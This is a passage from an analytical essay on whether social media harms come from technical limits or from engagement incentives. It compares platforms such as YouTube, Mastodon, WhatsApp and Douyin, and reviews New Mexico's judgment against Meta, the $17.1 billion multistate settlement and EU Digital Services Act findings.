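Other parts of the order needed no new technology. Meta has to let people report underage users in fewer steps, create a portal where schools can flag suspected accounts, and check the friends of any child whose account it removes for being under 13. It also has to look for users whose posts or profiles contradict the age they gave when signing up. If Meta could have done more of this earlier, it missed some children because it gave the work low priority. It would still have been hard to tell 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds by their behaviour, even for a company with no interest in profit.

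### A limit of technique or a limit of spending?

The main objection to all of this evidence is that when companies say they can't prevent a harm, they may mean only that they haven't paid to prevent it. The best example is YouTube's treatment of borderline videos. Borderline videos, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat, come close to breaking the site's rules without doing so. In January 2019, after years of criticism, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer of them. It paid human evaluators to judge videos, used their judgments to train its systems, and made more than 30 changes over the year. In December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time, on average, watching borderline videos it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

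YouTube was still selling advertisements, and it used ordinary methods. Control improved because the company decided to work on it, which suggests that the earlier lack of control was partly a matter of priorities. However, YouTube produced the figure itself, for a category it had defined, and the figure doesn't show how many harmless videos lost their audience. The task was also easier than removing hate speech, because a video wrongly classed as borderline stayed on the site, where subscribers could still find it. YouTube could therefore tolerate false alarms that would do much more harm if videos were deleted automatically.

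Hiring is one way to test the objection. If a company hires more people and the harm falls roughly in proportion, the limit was money. According to ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*, human reviewers cost Facebook $104 million a year in 2019, and software was cheaper. The reviewers cost roughly 0.15% of Facebook's revenue that year, which was about $70.7 billion.

More reviewers could check everything the classifier flags. In the top row of the table, it flagged 10,470 posts in a million, which people could check in about 87 hours at 30 seconds each. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter. At the same rate, Meta would need about 36,000 full-time reviewers to check 200 billion pieces for hate speech alone. That would be very expensive, but a company of Meta's size could afford it, so part of what looks like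 a limit of the classifier is the cost of hiring reviewers. However, more reviewers wouldn't settle what counts as hate speech, and they might disagree about many of the 10,470 posts.

Posts that users have reported are an easier test of moderation, because the company doesn't have to search the whole feed for them. In January and February 2026, researchers from the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. Meta may have judged that some of this material was within its rules, which are looser than the League would like. But the difficulty of finding a few hateful posts among millions can't explain the low rate.

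When a company doesn't use a known method of preventing a failure, that is also evidence against a technical limit. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of 2022 data on 7,601 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, who had each rejected or reported at least one video. About 8% of them later saw a video they had already rejected or reported. An app can prevent this without prediction by keeping a list of the videos each person has turned down and not showing them again.

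De Toni and colleagues also propose a way to limit unwanted videos that people haven't seen yet. The platform chooses a target, such as recommending no more than 1% of videos that the user would reject. Using data from users whose rejections it already knows, it raises the minimum score for recommending a video until the average share of rejected videos is slightly below the target. The margin allows for the limited sample, and with data from 999 users, the share would have to be about 0.90%. The platform fills any gaps with videos the person has watched before without complaint. The method guarantees the target on average, provided that new users resemble the earlier ones, and it works with any ranking model.

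It can't guarantee anything for a particular person, and it counts a video as unwanted only if the user would press the button. Among the Kuaishou users, 60% had pressed it for fewer than one video in 1,000. Someone who lingers on a video that makes them miserable but never reports it would get no protection. Similarly, in Meta's internal study of eating-disorder content, the posts its tools missed broke no rule.

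Newer methods are harder to judge because a company needs time to adopt them. In 2024, Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find hostile political posts. Meta said in December 2025 that it would move to such models "over the next few years". Running one on every Facebook post costs far more than running one on the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Ordinary engineering work could explain a delay of a year or two, but a five-year delay would be hard to explain without considering the budget.

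The best test would be to compare Meta with a platform that has similar resources but earns nothing from attention. If that platform found hate speech or underage users much more reliably, Meta's failures would look like choices. If it did no better, they would more likely reflect a technical limit. For age detection, the comparison would have to involve a country with different privacy law, because in the United States COPPA restricts the training data of every commercial platform.

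## Comparing platforms with different business models and designs

If advertising money is the main cause of these harms, platforms without advertising should cause less of them, and if recommendation is the main cause, platforms that recommend nothing should do better. There are platforms with both advertising and recommendation, with only one of them, and with neither.

| | Feed ranked by a recommender | No recommender in the main feed |
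|---|---|---|
| Funded mainly by advertising | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X | Instagram just before 2016 |
| Funded in other ways | Netflix, public broadcasters' apps | Mastodon, WhatsApp's private chats |

Comparing platforms can suggest what causes harm but can't isolate the cause, because platforms with different business models and designs also differ in size, purpose and the people who join. Wikipedia differs from social media in more than being a nonprofit. It has no feed, and its editors can delete whatever doesn't help to write an encyclopedia. Its funding may therefore have little to do with why it is less toxic, although *Can Social Media Be Fixed?*, Northeastern University's interview with four researchers, mentions the common view that its nonprofit status is the reason.

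### Subscriptions and public funding

Even without advertisers, a company may use engagement as a proxy for retention, which is slow to measure because a subscriber may cancel only once in several years. Viewing produces new data every night. In 2015 two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, wrote that the time members spent watching was strongly correlated with whether they kept subscribing, so the company looked at viewing time as well as cancellations when it tested changes to its recommender. This differs from Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which a service that charges a fixed fee has no reason to be addictive because it earns nothing from extra viewing.

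Netflix is a poor comparison for studying misinformation or body image on social media, because it chooses its own films and series. YouTube Premium is a closer comparison, since it removes advertisements from the same library of videos. However, YouTube pays creators a share of the subscription money according to how much subscribers watch, so creators still gain from longer viewing. YouTube could ask Premium subscribers and users who see advertisements how often they regret what they watched, though people who pay for Premium were probably heavier users before they subscribed.

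Public broadcasters such as the BBC also recommend programmes. They need large audiences to justify their funding, but they recommend only from a catalogue that editors have approved. A stranger's false health claim therefore can't reach the homepage, even if the ranking algorithm would favour it. If public broadcasters' apps contain little misinformation, this is probably because of the editors rather than the public funding.

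*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Ekstra Bladet, a commercial Danish tabloid, to test a method editors could use to shift recommendations towards a chosen mix of topics. The method multiplies an article's predicted probability of a click by the topic's target share divided by its current share, then rescales the results. If crime would get 30% of recommendations and the editors want it to get 18%, the method multiplies the probability for each crime article by 0.6.

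Shifting recommendations towards the editors' usual mix of topics slightly improved predictions of what readers clicked, while giving every topic an equal share generally made the predictions worse. So respecting editors' judgment needn't reduce engagement. But Kruse and colleagues used only past clicks from readers whose choices the editors had already narrowed, and they haven't tested the method on a live site.

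### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon is a network of independently run servers. It carries no advertising, and its home feed shows posts in chronological order, so studying it tests both predictions at once.

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed over 10 million posts linking to news across Mastodon, Bluesky, LinkedIn, X and three right-leaning platforms. On all seven, posts that linked to lower-quality news sites drew more engagement than the same user's posts that linked to better ones. Because the comparison was between posts by the same user, the result couldn't come from popular accounts sharing poor sources.

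No ranking had promoted these posts in Mastodon's home feeds. The most likely explanation is that people react more to such news even without advertising or recommendation. A ranking could still magnify this preference. Suppose a platform gives each post an audience in proportion to the engagement it got in the previous round. A post that gets 10% more engagement per viewer than another in each round would have a 61% larger audience after five rounds. Mosleh and colleagues measured engagement, not how many people saw each post, so their result doesn't show how much X magnifies the preference.

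The amount of low-quality news varied more across platforms than people's reaction to it. People shared more of it on right-leaning platforms, which suggests that who joins a platform matters a great deal. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* reports that the data came from January 2024, when Bluesky still required an invitation. Its users were an unusual group at the time, so a low rate of misinformation among them would be weak evidence about Bluesky's design.

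A platform without a central company may also lack central moderators. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) compared users of Mastodon with users of Threads, Meta's rival to X. Mastodon users' posts were more toxic on average, though both averages were below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper suggests that Mastodon's lack of central moderation is part of the reason. The difference is small, but both predictions imply the opposite result.

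### Large differences between advertising-funded platforms

Platforms that share a business model can have very different results. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, has twice led a project to measure misinformation on six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. For the second measurement, professional fact-checkers judged a random sample of 500 posts per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected (*SIMODS Report 2*, 2026).

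The table combines the main results from Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* and *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. The last column compares interactions per post for low-credibility accounts with those for high-credibility accounts of similar size.

| Platform | Misinformation as a share of views of posts on public-interest topics (first measurement) | Engagement advantage of low-credibility accounts (second measurement) |
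|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 20% | About 2 times |
| Facebook | About 13% | About 9 times |
| X | About 11% | About 10 times |
| Instagram | About 8% | About 4 times |
| YouTube | About 8% | About 11 times |
| LinkedIn | About 2% | Not significant |

All six platforms sell advertisements and recommend posts, so neither fact alone can explain a tenfold difference between TikTok and LinkedIn. People use LinkedIn under their own names, in front of employers and colleagues, which may restrain them. LinkedIn also earns money from recruiters and subscriptions, so its business model differs somewhat from the others'.

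YouTube has the largest engagement advantage but a fairly low share of misinformation, while TikTok has a small advantage and the highest share. A large advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large share, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods. The advantage may have more to do with audiences than with ranking, because followers of a fringe account may be keener than followers of a national newspaper.

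LinkedIn's result may not contradict Mosleh and colleagues' finding, because the two studies made different comparisons. A LinkedIn user might get more reactions by sharing a dubious article than a sound one, even if dubious outlets do no better on LinkedIn than reputable outlets of the same size.

In New Mexico's case against Meta, educators told the state's First Judicial District Court that Instagram caused the most problems in their schools, even though more American teenagers used YouTube (about 73%) and TikTok (57%) daily in 2024 than Instagram (50%). The court thought Meta's apps also differed in design, with an unusual emphasis on relationships between people. That emphasis is a plausible explanation for bullying and the pressure to keep checking messages, but the state had called the educators to testify against Meta, not to compare it with its rivals.

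### WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so comparing them keeps the owner the same while the design varies. The New Mexico court found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the public nuisance the court ordered Meta to abate. It reasoned that WhatsApp recommends neither content nor people, whereas Facebook and Instagram introduce adults to children they would not otherwise have met.

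Meta's documents support this reasoning. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. A June 2019 document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. A psychiatrist testified that predators also reach children through WhatsApp. The court accepted that WhatsApp's encryption might put adolescents at risk, but decided that the benefits to privacy outweighed this risk.

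The finding covers sexual exploitation and content that harms minors, but not misinformation, which can spread widely through private messages without any recommender. In 2018 false rumours about child kidnappers circulated on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed more than a dozen people. Before Brazil's election that year, Cristina Tardáguila, Fabrício Benevenuto and Pablo Ortellado studied 347 WhatsApp groups that anyone could join and found that only four of the 50 most widely shared political images were entirely true. WhatsApp had no advertisements at the time, and has since added them only outside private chats.

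People forwarded these messages by hand, and encryption prevented WhatsApp from reading them and demoting the false ones. WhatsApp could still count how often users had forwarded a message. After the killings in India, it limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. In April 2020 it reduced the limit to a single chat for messages already forwarded through a long chain of people, and it reported that such messages fell by 70%. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them were false. But the change shows that a platform can slow rumours without a recommender to adjust or a classifier to recognise them. Facebook's staff similarly proposed slowing long chains of reshares.

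### Douyin and TikTok

ByteDance built two apps that recommend short videos, TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. In 2021 Douyin limited users it had identified as under 14 to 40 minutes a day, locked them out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and gave them a separate feed with videos such as science experiments and museum tours. TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18 in 2023, but most teenagers could keep watching by entering a passcode. In 2024 NPR reported from documents in a Kentucky lawsuit that TikTok's time-limit tool had reduced average use in tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

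ByteDance therefore knew how to build a strict limit but chose a weak one for TikTok. This is good evidence that incentives explain compulsive use, at least with respect to time limits.

However, the Chinese state changed what Douyin knows about its users as well as the company's incentives. A revised law on the protection of minors took effect in June 2021 and required online services to offer controls on time, access and spending for children. Chinese users also have to register with their real identities, which gives Douyin much better information about age than TikTok has elsewhere. That helps Douyin tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, but it reduces privacy in a way that many countries wouldn't accept. It also gives a government with strict censorship more say over what children watch.

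Strict rules don't guarantee that children will use a platform less, because they can borrow an adult's account. David Zendle and colleagues studied China's 2019 limits on minors' video gaming and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. They couldn't separate children from adults in their data, so they may have missed a decline among children. Although the difference between Douyin and TikTok is strong evidence of what ByteDance could build, it doesn't reliably show how much healthier Chinese teenagers are as a result.

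### A simulated network

Real platforms differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, so some researchers build artificial ones. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network of 500 users, with no company earning money from their attention. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose each user's actions. Every user had a persona based on a real respondent to an American election survey, including age, income, religion, party and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody.

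Across five runs, an average of about 92% of follows were within the same political group. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one run the correlation was close to zero.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. The basic version of their model doesn't quite show this, because it included a simple form of engagement ranking. Each user saw ten posts, five from people they followed and five from strangers, and the model favoured strangers' posts that already had many reposts. One of their six interventions is a fairer test because it showed strangers' newest posts instead. The table reports inequality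 as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and 1 if one person has them all.

| Intervention | Result compared with the basic version |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts | Inequality of followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but partisan users' advantage grew and political clustering didn't fall |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Inequality fell by less, and nothing else improved |
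| Show more posts from political opponents | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Follows within the same group fell from 92% to 87% and partisan users' advantage shrank, but inequality rose slightly |
| Hide repost and follower counts | Users followed and reposted more, with little effect on the network's structure |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect |

Engagement ranking thus caused much of the inequality in this simulation, but not the political clustering. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that reposts cause the clustering and the remaining inequality. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the network grows around provocative users. If that is right, a company could give up both advertising and ranking and still have a divided network. The simulation didn't measure compulsive use, body image or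 belief in false claims, so it provides little direct evidence about those harms.

Critics doubt that such simulations show how people behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a network of 100 artificial users who discussed AI regulation. Connecting like-minded users modestly more often at the start raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten also strengthened this clustering. In a separate game, describing the same persona in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with one language model but hardly changed it with another.

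Larooij and Törnberg had repeated their basic simulation with two other models and got the same broad pattern, which answers part of this criticism. But *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that artificial users have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour and write posts with little variety, which is a serious weakness in a study of provocative content. Language models also learned how partisans behave partly from text that people wrote on platforms with ranked feeds, so the artificial users' behaviour may already reflect the recommenders that the simulation is supposed to leave out.

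*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), from a team that includes Meta, provides some evidence in favor of simulations. It exposed 13,835 artificial users to real posts from X. Adding verified news to their feeds changed engagement in the same direction as in a comparable study of people. This supports using simulations to choose which interventions to try on people, but it is much weaker support for a claim about why social networks go wrong.

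### How test accounts work

Researchers can also study a real recommender with test accounts they control, often called sock puppets. They register each account with a chosen age and interest and route its traffic through the country they want to study. A program then watches or skips videos according to a rule, and the researchers record what the platform recommends next. If two accounts differ only in their behaviour, a large enough difference between their feeds must come from how the recommender responds to that behaviour.

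The rule can be simple or elaborate. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), each account was assigned an interest in gaming, food or both, and watched about 500 videos a day. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), a language model predicts how a user with a particular opinion would react to a video, based on information such as its description and transcript.

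The Center for Countering Digital Hate used accounts of this kind to study eating disorders in 2022. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds on TikTok in four countries and paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. At the fastest, TikTok recommended eating-disorder content within eight minutes. Accounts whose usernames suggested a wish to lose weight received about three times as many harmful videos as the others. But the researchers used only eight accounts, for half an hour each, and counted recovery videos along with videos that promoted disorders.

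The Center's earlier audit of Instagram, in late 2020, recorded 104 recommended posts with misinformation across 15 accounts. Accounts that followed only recognised health authorities received none. Instagram recommended false claims to people who had shown an interest in related material, but evidently not to everyone.

Real users report similar experiences. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents, in which 43% said they had received content promoting eating disorders without looking for it. Their memories may be unreliable, and a person can attract such videos just by lingering on one. Test accounts don't rely on memory, but they have other limitations.

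A test account usually has no friends, no history and only one interest. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising to minors, acknowledges that its new, single-interest accounts may not show how the app treats a teenager with several interests and a long history. A test account that lingers on every dieting video also gives TikTok a much clearer signal than a girl who watches two of them between clips of football and her friends. Such an account can show what TikTok can recommend, but not how many girls receive a feed like that.

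These results may also become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies three years later and found significant changes. Repeating them took about nine months of work. Watching a video for longer now affected recommendations most. On TikTok's website, following other accounts seemed to have no effect on recommendations, even for accounts that weren't automated. Kaplan and colleagues therefore had good reason to test the "Not Interested" button in the mobile app rather than on the website, which most earlier audits had used.

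### Separating the algorithm from the user's choices

People might look for extreme videos even if a recommender didn't offer them, so showing that it offers them doesn't prove that it makes people watch more. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's friend recommender that addressed this problem by having some test accounts use the recommendations and others ignore them. The accounts that ignored the recommender ended up with more uniform networks. But those accounts chose friends by a rule the researchers had written, so the result depends on how well that rule imitates people.

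*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) replaced the invented rule with 125 real viewing histories chosen from a panel of American desktop users. Most came from people who watched a lot of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same history for all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

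For each automated account that followed recommendations, the researchers subtracted the average partisanship of the videos it watched from that of the videos the real person watched. They call the difference the user's preference. It was small for centrists and large for heavy viewers of far-right videos, whose automated counterparts drifted towards the centre. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 widened the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty more would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or roughly one standard deviation of the partisanship score.

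In a second experiment, accounts watched far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist user's viewing history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos. They lingered on the homepage, especially if the account had watched 120 far-right videos before switching instead of 30. Someone who wants to stop seeing such videos can therefore do so by watching others, though not immediately.

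These results count against the claim that YouTube draws ordinary viewers steadily towards extremes. They apply only to the period after YouTube's 2019 effort to recommend fewer borderline videos, and only to desktop computers. The accounts also watched at an accelerated pace.

The comparison also has a deeper limit, because the real person's 120 videos may include many that YouTube had recommended, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the person's tastes. Suppose the homepage shows 15 videos, three of them far-right. An account that picks at random will choose a far-right video 20% of the time, while a real person might choose one every time. By Hosseinmardi and colleagues' measure, the recommender then has a moderating effect, even though it supplied every far-right video the person watched. YouTube could still reduce the person's far-right viewing by offering fewer of these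 videos.

How much this would reduce extreme viewing overall depends on whether people look elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research finding that the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed, because its users found replacements on other sites.

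## What courts and regulators have found

Courts can compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath, so trials can uncover evidence that outside researchers can't get. In March 2026 two American juries found against Meta. In August a judge in New Mexico ordered it to change Facebook and Instagram, and 47 states settled with it. The European Commission has also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. These decisions concern who must pay and what must change, and a court can often settle both questions without deciding whether a company could have controlled its recommender system.

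### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first phase of the trial, a jury considered whether Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the state's First Judicial District Court considered, without a jury, whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community.

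The jury had to count the New Mexicans under 18 who used Meta's platforms because the company hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used them if it had. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million. The penalty is for what Meta told people or left out, and has little to do with how it ranks posts. But it is relevant to the incentive explanation, because a company can warn users about a risk without knowing how to remove it.

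In his judgment of 6 August, Biedscheid went further and found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. The evidence he relied on included internal documents such as the 2018 report on "addictive-like" features. He concluded that the platforms were a substantial contributing factor in the state's youth mental health crisis, and that their recommendations had put children in contact with adults who exploited them.

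Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could order the factory to stop its emissions but couldn't close it. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. He described the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and the harm to children as pollution that spreads to schools, hospitals and the police.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage. The fund allots $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening, and the rest to prevention, referrals and administration. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer one would pay for harms that don't yet exist. He also reduced the amount because other companies share the blame. With the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million. The company said it would appeal, according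 to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The judge's restrictions last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### The estimate that social media caused 21% of cases

Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. Among those with at least one mental health concern, he estimated the share at 21%. He drew on the medical literature and a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students, and adjusted for other influences that the survey had recorded.

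The two figures imply that about 48 in 100 young people have a concern, and that the number would be 38 without social media. The difference of 10 is 21% of 48. Epidemiologists call this an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not exist without the exposure. Ward also gave fractions for particular problems.

| Problem | Share of cases attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |
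| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |

Ward could adjust only for what the survey had measured, so anything it measured poorly, such as loneliness, could have inflated his estimates.

Other evidence from the trial suggests the depression figure is too high. High school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Even if social media caused that whole gap, it would account for 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or 26%, of cases among these frequent users, and a smaller share of cases among all students. Ward's 26% covers all young people, so he must also attribute a good deal of depression to less frequent use.

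Ward's overall estimate also implies a larger effect than experiments have found. If symptoms follow a bell curve and social media shifts everyone by the same amount, reducing the affected share from 48% to 38% takes a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations. Quitting Facebook improved mood by only 0.06 standard deviations in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but those participants were adults who gave up one app for six weeks. Ward could therefore still be right about teenagers who grow up without any social media, but no experiment has tested that.

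Meta's expert Justin McCrary criticised Ward's analysis, but Judge Biedscheid thought McCrary's own presentation of the data was incomplete. Three other Meta experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from clinicians. He also remarked that none of the three regularly treats patients, though this is a weak response to a statistical argument. He reasoned that, regardless of Ward's percentages, features that count popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

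Even if Ward's 21% estimate were exactly right, it wouldn't help decide between the incentive and control explanations. He compared the present with a world that has no social media, so his figure includes the effects of cruel messages from classmates, late-night chats with friends and every company's apps. Testing the incentive explanation would require comparing the present with the best design Meta could feasibly have used. If that design would have reduced the number of affected young people from 48 in 100 to 40, Meta's incentives could explain up to eight of the ten cases Ward attributes to social media. If it would have reduced the number only to 47, they could explain at most one, but Ward's estimate would still be 21%.

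### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on algorithms, testified that a recommender system is optimised for whatever goals its developers set. Meta's developers had chosen engagement, for teenagers as well as adults. He said they could instead optimise it for education, or give safety and well-being more weight and rely less on users' impulses. With any of these goals, the system would use Meta's enormous store of data to improve over time. "Right now it's getting better at showing engaging content," he told the court.

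Biedscheid accepted that engagement isn't the only possible goal. This supports the incentive explanation, since Meta chose engagement and could have chosen another goal. But a recommender system can improve only at what its developers can measure, and Narayanan's list doesn't include a measure of how a post affects a teenager's well-being. Education is easier to test, although adding credible news to feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge didn't measurably improve people's knowledge.

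The state asked the court to order changes to Meta's algorithms, and Biedscheid refused. He called the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He thought they would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. He also thought they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, like putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution.

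His complaint about vagueness is about the difficulty of specifying a goal. A court can check an order to stop sending notifications after 10 p.m. by reading the company's logs. To check an order to rank posts in teenagers' interests, it would have to decide what those interests are, how to measure them and how much improvement is enough. Biedscheid rejected the state's request for an independent monitor for much the same reason. The monitor would have had to decide which pollutants to test for and what level of each was acceptable.

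He did order one precise change to the recommendations, barring Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them. Meta can follow this rule without a theory of well-being, but it has to know its users' ages.

The state also wanted restrictions on autoplay and infinite scroll. Biedscheid agreed that these features make it hard for many teenagers to stop using the apps, but he declined to restrict them, partly because they affect how Meta presents content and partly because the whole industry uses them. Only Meta was before the court, and he thought limiting its apps alone could put them at too great a competitive disadvantage. He left such rules to legislators and government agencies.

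The same thing can happen in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where a company that drops its addictive features loses attention unless its rival drops them too, so it has an incentive to keep them that it can't remove on its own. It is uncertain how far this applies to Meta, because Biedscheid didn't estimate how many users Meta would lose.

The two difficulties make each other harder to solve. A law covering every platform would remove the competitive disadvantage, but legislators would still have to define a good ranking. And if researchers found a reliable measure of well-being, a company that adopted it alone might lose users to rivals.

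The measures the judge did order for problematic use were largely Meta's own proposals. Meta must stop most notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours, and hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees to show them. It must also limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. A teenager who scrolls for two hours every night would never reach that limit. It would affect the heaviest users, such as the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook, who spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month.

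Biedscheid relied on information to address the dangers he felt unable to remove. During their first month, new users under 18 will see daily screens with advice on using the platforms safely, including how to reset the algorithm if it keeps showing them the same kind of content. This leaves teenagers to do much of the work themselves, and the tests of "Not interested" buttons on YouTube and TikTok suggest that correcting a feed takes persistence. Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) reports that Torrez called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online.

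### Los Angeles and the multistate settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Those percentages don't measure how much each app affected her, which nobody could observe, and they can't be extended to other users. But a court hearing one plaintiff's case can examine her history in more detail than a statewide estimate allows.

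The largest case began in 2023, when 29 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had deliberately designed features to addict children, hidden this from the public, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta settled about a week later, before a verdict, shortly after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had begun to testify and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to appear.

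Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several US territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Reports of the total differ slightly because some are rounded. The number of states also varies between reports because only 29 of those that settled were in the federal case. Nine other attorneys general had filed lawsuits in their own states, and the deal includes states outside both groups.

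As Ortutay describes the proposed terms, Meta agreed to:

- enforce a "hard cap" on children's daily use, with pauses
- stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- introduce "robust" checks on users' ages
- limit like counts and other features that encourage social comparison
- add content controls against bullying and harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm
- make parental controls stronger and easier to use

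Meta agreed to set time limits and turn off notifications when a trial could have brought a large penalty and questioning of its chief executive. It already had the tools to do both, which suggests that it could have acted earlier. The agreement comes close to testing whether changing incentives without changing technology reduces harm, but it is too early to measure the result. It is less clear that Meta can deliver the age checks and content controls it also promised. Its screening tools missed nearly all the sensitive content in its own study of teenagers' feeds.

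Meta's $17.1 billion settlement is large for a consumer protection case, but it equals only about 8.5% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or about a month's revenue. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). Whether the settlement changes Meta's incentives depends less on its size relative to revenue than on whether the company expects to pay again. An enforceable time limit makes future engagement less profitable, which a single payment for past conduct doesn't do.

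The settlement resolves the states' claims. School districts and families have brought their own claims against Meta and other companies. The districts' claims concern burdens that New Mexico's educators also described, such as the hours staff spend on conflicts that begin online.

### Proceedings in the European Union

The European Commission can apply rules to several competitors at once, which the New Mexico court couldn't do. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and take reasonable, effective steps to reduce them (Article 35). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue.

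In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach because of its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

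In July the Commission reached the same preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. According to its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about how long minors use its apps at night. The Commission also found that teenagers can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, even those on by default, and that parental controls work only for parents with enough technical skill and time.

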